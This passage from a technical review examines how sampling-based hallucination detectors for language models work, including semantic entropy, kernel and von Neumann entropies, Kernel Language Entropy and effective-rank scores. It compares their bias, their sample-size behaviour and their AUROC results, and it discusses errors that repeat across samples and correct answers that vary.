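We can compare the three on a model that always gives the same meaning in a new wording, with a similarity of 0.9 between any two wordings:

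| Samples (N) | Von Neumann entropy | Truncated, t = 2 | Order-2 entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The von Neumann entropy keeps rising because each new wording adds another small eigenvalue, and small eigenvalues contribute a lot to −Σ λ ln λ. The truncated score does not move, but with t = 2 it can never exceed 0.69, so it cannot separate two meanings from ten. (Ospanov and Farnia used t = 10,000 for their large collections.)

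The order-2 entropy converges quickly because squaring makes small eigenvalues negligible. Most of its bias comes from pairing each answer with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. Leaving out those pairs makes the estimate of Σλ² unbiased, though taking the logarithm brings back a little bias. However, order-2 entropy gives little weight to rare meanings. For the 90/10 question, its true value is 0.20 nats, compared with a Shannon entropy of 0.33.

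### Kernel width takes the place of dimension

When entropy is estimated from a similarity matrix, the number of samples needed depends on how quickly the eigenvalues shrink, whereas for nearest-neighbour estimators it depends on the dimension of the embeddings. If three eigenvalues hold nearly all the probability, ten answers may be enough, even if each embedding has 1,536 numbers. If a hundred eigenvalues matter equally, ten answers cannot reveal most of them.

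Bach's *Information Theory with Kernel Methods* (2022) studies the kernel covariance operator, the matrix that a kernel would produce with unlimited samples. In one example, with points spread evenly around a circle and a particular kernel of width σ, the eigenvalues are proportional to e^(−σ|j|), where j runs over the integers, and the entropy is exactly σ/sinh σ − ln tanh(σ/2). This gives 0.08 nats for σ = 5, 1.62 for σ = 1 and 3.99 for σ = 0.1. The points are the same in each case, but at σ = 0.1 the true entropy is far above 2.30 nats, the most that ten samples can show.

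The width has a similar effect on a batch of answers. The table gives the von Neumann entropy of two batches of ten unit-length embeddings under a Gaussian kernel. Every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9 in one batch, as paraphrases might, and 0.5 in the other.

| Kernel width σ | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
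| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A very narrow kernel treats every different wording as a separate answer, so the score becomes the plug-in entropy of the strings, which ignores meaning. A very wide kernel treats all answers as the same and gives a score near 0. A width of 0.7 separates the two batches best among the widths in the table, but the right width depends on how the embedding model spaces its vectors.

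The kernel's width also determines which quantity the detector estimates. Bach showed that, for smooth densities, kernel-based relative entropy approaches ordinary relative entropy as the kernel narrows. But a narrower kernel makes the eigenvalues decay more slowly, so the estimate needs more samples. With a wide kernel, the score can have low sampling error and still be far from semantic entropy.

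### What the convergence theorems imply for ten answers

Bach proved that, for a fixed kernel, the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate does not worsen with dimension, but it requires the probability density to stay above some minimum everywhere, and rare meanings make that minimum tiny. It also requires a constant that depends on the eigenvalues to be finite, and for K equally weighted, unrelated meanings that constant equals K. Having many possible meanings therefore remains a problem. Even where the rate holds, the theorem does not guarantee a small error at N = 10, and reducing the bound tenfold takes about a hundred times as many answers.

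Theorems with explicit numbers give no useful limit at this size:

- Farnia and colleagues bound the distance between one batch's score and the average score. At N = 10, their proof gives a 95% margin of 2.66 nats, wider than the whole scale from 0 to 2.30. Narrowing it to 0.2 nats takes about 21,600 answers. (They also print a simpler formula that gives 1.42 nats, but it leaves out one of the terms in the proof.) The bound does not cover bias.
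- Ospanov and Farnia bound the distance from the true entropy when the kernel has a finite number of dimensions. At 95% confidence the result applies only from 873 samples. For 768 dimensions and 20,000 samples it allows an error of 12.5 nats, when the entropy itself cannot exceed 6.64.
- Their bound for order-2 entropy holds for every kernel, but it limits the error in √(Σλ²), which lies between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence the limit stays above 1 until there are about 118 samples.

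These are worst-case limits, and actual errors can be much smaller. The image scores computed with cosine similarity had almost stopped changing at 5,000 samples, even though the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that sample size.

Physicists' sample bounds for the von Neumann entropy of quantum systems do not apply here, because physicists cannot read a quantum state directly. They must infer it from measurements, each of which disturbs the copy it measures. A detector has the full embedding of every sampled answer and can compute all the similarities, so its only sampling error comes from answers the model did not give.

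### Kernel Language Entropy

Kernel Language Entropy, from 2024, was an early use of von Neumann entropy in hallucination detection. Nikitin and colleagues kept the entailment checker but allowed partial scores. The checker compares each pair of answers in both directions. Each direction scores 1 if the first answer implies the second, 0.5 if the checker finds no clear relation, and 0 if they contradict. The strength of the link between the two answers is the sum of these scores, which ranges from 0 to 2.

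The method converts link strengths with a heat kernel, e^(−tL), because they do not form a kernel themselves. L is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each answer's total link strength on the diagonal and minus the individual links elsewhere. If heat starts on one answer and flows along the links for a time t, the kernel gives the amount that reaches each of the others. The software rescales the result so that every answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, divides by N, and takes the entropy. The time t works like a width, since increasing it gradually blends together all linked answers, which are separate when t is short.

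Nikitin and colleagues used ten answers and a default t of 0.3. With the basic Laplacian, ten contradictory answers score 2.30, ten answers with no clear relation score 1.30, and ten answers that all imply each other score 0.15. The painter's answers score 1.45 if naming different cities counts as a contradiction. A threshold chosen for semantic entropy therefore won't work for these scores.

The proof that the average rises with N does not apply to this score, because the similarity of two answers depends on the rest of the batch. Heat spreads faster in a larger batch because it has more paths. At t = 0.3, a batch in which all the answers imply each other scores 0.68 for five answers, 0.15 for ten and almost 0 for twenty. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag five agreeing answers and pass ten. Another version first groups the answers into clusters and applies the kernel to the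 clusters, so a unanimous batch scores 0 at any size.

Nikitin and colleagues choose t without labelled data by adding links to an artificial graph and rejecting values of t for which the entropy drops to zero after only a few links. This worked about as well as tuning on 100 labelled examples per dataset. Their 48 experiments compared kernels, link weights and settings but all used N = 10, so they do not show whether t = 0.3 suits other batch sizes.

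### Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy

*Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* replaces the entailment checker with embeddings (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, October 2026). It puts the question in front of each answer, embeds the combined text, and uses a Gaussian kernel to compute the link strengths. The remaining steps are the same, with t = 0.3 and N = 10. A link now has a strength of at most 1, so ten identical answers score 1.30 nats and ten unlinked answers score 2.30.

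They tried seven kernel widths. Averaged over six models and five datasets, AUROC was 0.794 at a width of 0.1, 0.769 at 0.2 and 0.750 at 0.7. The narrowest width did best, so an even narrower one might do better. They compared widths on the same datasets they used to report results, so the figure for the best width may be slightly too high.

At a width of 0.1, two embeddings of length 1 need a cosine similarity of 0.993 for a link strength of one half. Repeating the question in every text raises the similarities, but only nearly identical answers can have a strong link. In practice, the best setting therefore works more like sorting answers into groups than measuring small differences in meaning.

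Sankalpana and colleagues acknowledge having no principled rule for choosing the width. They did not vary N, but the best width could depend on it, because adding answers speeds up the flow of heat here too. The score is 1.30 for ten identical answers and 0.32 for twenty.

### The effective-rank score

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) samples ten answers and records the language model's middle-layer activations at the last token of each. These ten vectors form the columns of a matrix. The method, which has no kernel width to set, scales the matrix's singular values to sum to one, computes their entropy H, and reports e^H, the effective rank.

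Apart from a scaling factor, singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues used so far, so small values count for more. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the entropy is 0.48 nats instead of 0.20. For ten vectors with the same pairwise similarity, it is 1.76 instead of 0.50, which gives an effective rank of 5.8, and for twenty the effective rank is 11.0. Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as a count of semantic categories, but in this example it nearly doubles when the batch doubles, even if every answer has the same meaning.

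They did test other batch sizes, though only by AUROC. For Llama 2 7B, with one vector per answer, the results were:

| Dataset | N = 10 | N = 15 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.788 | 0.786 | 0.779 |
| SQuAD | 0.721 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| BioASQ | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Natural Questions | 0.703 | 0.718 | 0.728 |
| Average | 0.764 | 0.779 | 0.783 |

Most of the average gain in AUROC came between ten and fifteen answers, though on TriviaQA more answers slightly lowered it. With ten answers, using five layers per answer gave fifty vectors but an average AUROC of 0.760, slightly below the 0.764 from one layer. Extra vectors from the same answers give no information about what else the model might have answered.

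## Whether more samples or better estimators catch more wrong answers

A detector catches more wrong answers without raising more false alarms only if it moves wrong answers up the ranking relative to right ones. AUROC depends only on that ranking, so a correction that raises the scores without reordering them leaves AUROC unchanged. A new threshold doesn't help either, because every threshold on the corrected scores flags the same answers as some threshold on the original scores.

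At N = 5, the Miller–Madow correction makes the entropy estimates less biased, but the detector catches the same errors. The correction adds 0.1 nats for every meaning after the first. A five-sample batch with a higher plug-in score never has fewer meanings than one with a lower score, so the ranking of batches stays the same.

### When a correction changes the order

The Chao–Shen correction changes how some five-sample batches rank. The table compares four patterns of disagreement. For the James–Stein estimator, K is the number of meanings seen.

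| Cluster sizes | Plug-in | Miller–Madow | James–Stein | Chao–Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.36 |

The plug-in estimator scores a 4–1 split below a 3–2 split, and Chao–Shen scores it above. In the 4–1 split, one meaning appeared only once, which suggests that the sample missed other meanings, so Chao–Shen adds 0.29 nats. In the 3–2 split, every meaning appeared at least twice, so it adds only 0.03. The last two rows swap order for the same reason. James–Stein doesn't reverse either pair, but it gives the last two rows the same score.

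Which order better predicts a wrong answer depends on how the model goes wrong. Suppose all the right answers come from questions with a 90/10 split between two meanings, and all the wrong ones come from questions with a 50/50 split. A 3–2 split then occurs in 63% of batches for wrong answers and 8% for right answers, while a 4–1 split is about equally common in both (31% for wrong answers and 33% for right ones). The 3–2 split is much stronger evidence of an error, so the plug-in order is better, and switching to Chao–Shen lowers the AUROC by 0.18.

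Now suppose that when the model is wrong, it gives one meaning 60% of the time and otherwise a different rare meaning each time. Wrong answers then never produce a 3–2 split, because no rare meaning repeats, but they produce a 4–1 split in 26% of batches. Chao–Shen now ranks these splits better and raises the AUROC by 0.02. Real questions include both kinds of error, so only tests on real models can settle which estimator detects more wrong answers.

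### What the detection tests found

McCabe and colleagues compared 11 scores as error detectors on the same five models, again with ten samples per question. They calculated each score's AUROC on every combination of model and question set. To allow for chance, they then simulated repeated contests between pairs of scores, drawing each AUROC from its range of uncertainty. They used the wins and losses to estimate each score's strength and a 95% interval for its rank.

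| Score | What it uses | Rank (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| EigV | Degrees of entailment between answers | 1–3 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | Degrees of entailment between answers | 1–3 |
| Hybrid estimate of K | Cluster sizes and EigV | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy | Answer probabilities, ignoring meaning | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | Cluster sizes and the hybrid estimate of K | 4–5 |
| Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy | Word overlap between answers | 6 |
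| Number of clusters | Cluster sizes | 7–11 |
| Good–Turing estimate of K | Cluster sizes | 7–11 |
| Plug-in entropy | Cluster sizes | 7–11 |
| Chao–Shen entropy | Cluster sizes | 7–11 |
| Weighted semantic entropy | Clusters and answer probabilities | 7–11 |

EigV is the fractional count of meanings that the hybrid estimator borrows. The plain number of clusters and the Good–Turing estimate also measure the number of meanings, but they rank no better than the plug-in entropy, so EigV's high rank does not show that a detector should estimate the number of meanings rather than the entropy. EigV and Kernel Language Entropy both allow partial agreement between answers.

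Partial agreement helps because it breaks ties. Suppose the batches were unanimous for 60% of right answers and 25% of wrong answers. Every score based only on clusters would then tie on 15% of right-wrong pairs, and the AUROC counts each tie as half. A score that ordered 70% of those pairs correctly would raise the AUROC by 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03.

The ranking also shows that a more accurate entropy estimate can fail to improve detection of wrong answers. Chao–Shen had a lower mean squared error than the plug-in for every model and question set McCabe and colleagues tested, but the two have the same range of possible ranks. Predictive entropy ranked higher than both, even though it is a poor estimate of semantic entropy because it treats every different wording as a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues had found that semantic entropy clearly outperformed an entropy that ignores meaning,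 so such results may not carry over to other models and questions.

Ranks do not show how large the differences are. McCabe and Huang measured the size of these differences when they tested SENECA on five models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. They used six question sets, including arithmetic, biomedicine and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They took up to 1,000 questions from each set, left out any supporting passages, and combined the AUROCs with a method that medical researchers use to pool clinical trials.

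Five corrected estimators (Chao–Shen, Chao–Wang–Jost, James–Stein, Bonachela and SENECA) all had a higher pooled AUROC than both the counted and weighted versions of plain semantic entropy. But the best and worst of the five differed by only about 0.00055, a net difference of five or six in 10,000 comparisons between a wrong answer and a right one. The five had differed greatly in accuracy on simulated data with more than ten meanings.

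EigV again came first, followed by the hybrid entropy and a version of SENECA that takes its estimate of K from EigV. McCabe and Huang observe that detection is a ranking task and does not strictly test how well a method estimates entropy. They ranked the methods by the pooled values alone, without the simulated contests used in the earlier study.

The corrected estimators probably rank questions so similarly because many questions produce only one or two clusters. When ten answers fall into at most two clusters, Chao–Shen ranks batches exactly as the plug-in estimator does, so it can change the ranking only when a third meaning appears. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, counted the clusters in answers by Llama 3.1 70B and found that TriviaQA and SVAMP questions usually had one or two, while about 30% of SQuAD questions had six or more.

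### How AUROC changes with the number of samples

Most published curves of AUROC against N rise steeply at first and then flatten. The plug-in estimator in Ciosek and colleagues' experiments and Geometric Volume both followed this pattern.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well their own score, semantic structural entropy (SeSE), performs with different numbers of samples. SeSE links the sampled answers by degrees of entailment, arranges them in a tree of nested groups, and measures how much information it takes to locate an answer in the tree. The short-answer tests used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 4- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, on five question sets. On average across these tests, the gains from adding samples began to shrink at about five, though going to ten could still help.

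For long texts, Zhao and colleagues used two larger models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models for short accounts of people and other subjects, split each account into claims, and checked which of the sampled texts supported each claim. Detection was best with nine or ten texts, and adding more sometimes made it worse. They attribute the decline to unlikely tokens, which bring irrelevant content into a larger batch. However, drawing more texts does not change the chance that any one of them contains such a token, so the number of relevant texts grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant ones.

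*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) also varied the number of samples, N, using only the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3. AUROC generally rose with N for scores that compare sampled answers, but fluctuated without a steady gain for scores that average the confidence the model states in each answer.

The way a detector compares the answers can matter more than a few extra samples. Zhao and colleagues computed several scores from the same ten short answers per question, with these average AUROCs over the five question sets:

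| Model | Semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy | SeSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Kernel Language Entropy scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy, even without the advantage SeSE had of being tested by its own designers.

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows why extra samples cannot always make up for a crude comparison of answers. They asked two models where Albert Einstein was born. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Ulm, Germany", "Baden-Württemberg, Germany" or just "Germany", while Llama 3.2 3B answered Ulm, Bern or Vienna. With the cluster probabilities in the example, semantic entropy is 0.96 nats for the first model and 0.93 for the second, so the first model gets the higher score even though all its answers are true. More samples would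 make both estimates more precise but leave the order wrong. SeSE gives the first model the lower score, 1.11 against 1.42, because Ulm is in Baden-Württemberg and the first model's answers therefore support one another. The example shows how the scores treat variety, but not whether they detect errors, since the most common answer from both models is Ulm, which is correct.

### Larger and reasoning models

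Consistency still detects errors in larger models. On claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 (28% false) and Gemini 3 Flash (25% false), the counted form of semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.85 from ten texts, and SeSE had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.86. Zhao and colleagues tested 7,407 claims in all.

Semantic entropy was less effective at detecting wrong answers from GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Using five answers per question, Wang and Zhang measured an average AUROC across three question sets of 0.72 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.77 or 0.78 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and two sizes of Qwen 3. They suggest that GPT-5-mini may express the same meaning in more varied ways, which would lead a checker to classify equivalent answers as different.

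*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, using models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families with and without written-out reasoning. How well each method worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first. EigV and Deg, a similar score that adds up how strongly each answer agrees with the others, did best overall.

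Ou and colleagues also found that every method they compared gave larger models lower uncertainty scores. If this means larger models produce unanimous batches more often, corrections such as Chao–Shen and SENECA will have less effect on their scores, because these corrections leave the score of a unanimous batch at 0.

### Entailment, embeddings and stated confidence

Wang and Zhang's benchmark is the broadest test of whether a detector should compare answers by entailment or by embeddings. It covers 24 methods that need only the text of the answers. The sampling methods all scored the same low-temperature answers, graded for correctness by GPT-5.1, so their AUROCs differ only because of how they score answers. The table averages results across four models on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, with up to 500 questions from each dataset and five samples per question.

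| Score | How it compares answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Entailment, without clusters | 0.783 |
| Deg | Entailment, without clusters | 0.782 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | Entailment, without clusters | 0.781 |
| EigV | Entailment, without clusters | 0.776 |
| SINdex | Embeddings, with clusters | 0.771 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | Embeddings, without clusters | 0.765 |
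| Semantic entropy | Entailment, with clusters | 0.761 |

Wang and Zhang attribute entailment's advantage to the kind of mistakes models make. Two answers that differ only in a date or a name can have very similar embeddings, yet at most one is right. An entailment checker is trained to detect such conflicts.

The best entailment scores are only 0.01 to 0.02 ahead of the embedding scores. Semantic entropy is behind both, although it uses entailment too, probably because sorting answers into clusters discards the checker's degrees of certainty. In this test, discarding them hurt performance more than replacing entailment with embeddings did.

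The ranking of methods also changes between models. For GPT-5-mini on CoQA, the two embedding scores had AUROCs of 0.763 and 0.747, higher than those of every entailment score in the table. This is weak evidence because GPT-5-mini gets about 95% of CoQA questions right, leaving about 25 wrong answers among 500. With so few errors, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06.

A detector can also use its samples to ask the model how confident it is. In one method Wang and Zhang tested, the model lists several candidate answers in a single response and gives them probabilities that sum to 1. One such response had an average AUROC of 0.771, slightly above semantic entropy with five responses. Averaging the stated probabilities over five responses raised the AUROC to 0.825, well above the best score based on disagreement alone. The comparison is not exact because this method can choose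 a different final answer. Its answers were right 70.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the other methods.

Stated confidence may help because it can be low even when the model gives the same answer every time, whereas another sample shows only whether the model repeats itself.

### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible score, so the error can at best tie with right answers that are also unanimous. Extra samples can make such errors harder to find, because right answers with some variation are less likely to look unanimous in a larger batch and so more likely to score above the error.

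Suppose all the right answers come from 90/10 questions. For 60% of the wrong answers, the model alternates evenly between two meanings, and for the other 40% it repeats the same mistake every time. The plug-in estimator then has these AUROCs:

| Samples (N) | Alternating errors | Repeated errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
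| 20 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Detection of the alternating errors becomes almost perfect, but the overall AUROC peaks near ten samples and then falls. It would fall less if more right answers never varied. This kind of mixture could explain why larger batches sometimes lower the AUROC in real tests, such as those of Zhao and colleagues on long texts.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) measured how common repeated errors are by drawing three answers to each question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write one token at a time, while LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects.

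A question counted as a hallucination if none of the three answers contained the correct one. Darshan and colleagues called the error a "Ghost" if at least two of the three answers matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. In one Ghost error, a model answered three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, but the correct answer is football. In one Flickering error, it gave three different composers for *The Mission*, none of them Ennio Morricone.

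The table shows how well disagreement between the three answers detected each kind of error on TriviaQA. The last column averages the two AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind of error was.

| Model | Share of errors that were repeated | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 77% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 | 77% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
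| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Dream | 30% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Disagreement is worse at detecting Dream's varying errors than LLaDA's, but its overall AUROC is much higher for Dream because fewer of Dream's errors repeat. A detector's AUROC can therefore depend as much on the kind of mistakes the model makes as on the quality of the score. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of hallucinations. The AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on varying ones.

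Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap is circular, because agreement between the answers both defines the two groups and determines the score. They therefore kept the groups fixed and tried two other scores, one based on the words in the full responses and the other on embeddings. The gap between varying and repeated errors fell from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 with the first and 0.08–0.26 with the second, but it remained in all 12 combinations. Both scores still measure how much the same three responses differ, so they are not fully independent of the groups.

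The share of repeated errors also overstates how many errors a larger batch of samples would miss. If a model gives each of two wrong answers half the time, at least two of any three samples must match, so the error always counts as repeated, just like an error that never varies. But the two answers give a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, and ten samples would almost always include both.

Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 of the same questions. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated its error and Dream's answers varied, while the reverse happened on only 17. Both models repeated an error on 67.

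Other evidence can catch some of the repeated errors. For the two diffusion models, Darshan and colleagues trained a detector on how a single answer formed, including when each token became fixed and how confident the model was beforehand. Without comparing answers, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. LLaDA's average confidence was of little use by comparison, since on TriviaQA it was 0.951 for right answers and 0.950 for wrong ones.

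Repeated errors can also be expected on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, since a model that has learned a misconception may choose it every time. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.692 on this dataset, while a method that has the model explain the case for every option before stating its confidence reached 0.858. The multiple-choice format may account for part of the difference, because it gives the second method a complete list of alternatives to compare.

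### Right answers that differ

Semantic entropy can be high even when every answer is correct, because some questions have many correct answers and others have one that can be given in more or less detail. McCabe and colleagues therefore describe such scores as indicators of semantic diversity, which often accompanies errors but is not a measure of them.

Two questions that Zhao and colleagues put to Llama 3.1 8B illustrate the problem. One was which organs lupus mostly affects. The model's low-temperature answer (skin, kidneys and heart) was marked right, but its ten sampled answers listed various combinations of organs. Sorting them by the organs they name gives clusters of 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a plug-in score of 1.83 nats.

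The other question asked which financial statement involves every part of the accounting equation. The low-temperature answer, "accounting equation", was wrong. Five of the ten samples gave the correct answer, the balance sheet, three gave some form of cash flow statement, and two gave other statements. The score is 1.17 nats, so the detector would rank the right answer about lupus as more suspicious than the wrong one about accounting. This example also shows that the answer being judged may not appear in the batch.

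When correct answers vary more than wrong ones, taking more samples makes a detector more likely to rank a correct answer as more suspicious than a wrong one. Suppose a model gives each of 20 correct answers to one question equally often, and guesses evenly among five wrong answers to another. The true entropies are 3.00 and 1.61 nats. With two samples, the detector ranks the correct answer as more suspicious 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. This rises to 87% with five samples and is practically certain with enough samples, because more samples reduce the bias that hid the difference in entropy. A correction for unseen meanings can have the same effect, because it raises scores most for questions with many possible answers.

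Two changes can reduce these false alarms without more samples. One is to reword the question so that it has a single correct answer, for instance by asking for all the continents instead of any one of them. The other is to give the detector a rule for when a less detailed answer agrees with a more detailed one, which would help with cases like Einstein's birthplace.

### What the method was meant to catch

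Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch only arbitrary errors (confabulations). On this view, repeated errors need a different tool, and including them in a test understates how well the detector catches the errors it was designed for. Darshan and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96 on varying errors with only three samples, which supports this defence.

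However, a score based on disagreement will almost inevitably do well on a test restricted to arbitrary errors, because researchers identify those errors by sampling the model repeatedly and keeping the ones on which the samples disagree. A fairer test would use one set of samples to choose the errors and a fresh set to score them, but even that would mainly measure whether disagreement persists from one set to the next.

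A low score means that the answer is unlikely to be arbitrary, but it could still be a repeated mistake. How much protection the detector gives depends on the model. Only 23% of LLaDA's errors on TriviaQA varied across all three samples, compared with 84% of Dream's on PopQA. Users who don't know this share for their model cannot tell how many errors remain among the answers that pass.

The defence does not cover the lupus question either. The model's lists of organs changed arbitrarily from sample to sample, but the answer was right. Confabulations are both wrong and arbitrary, and semantic entropy measures only arbitrariness.
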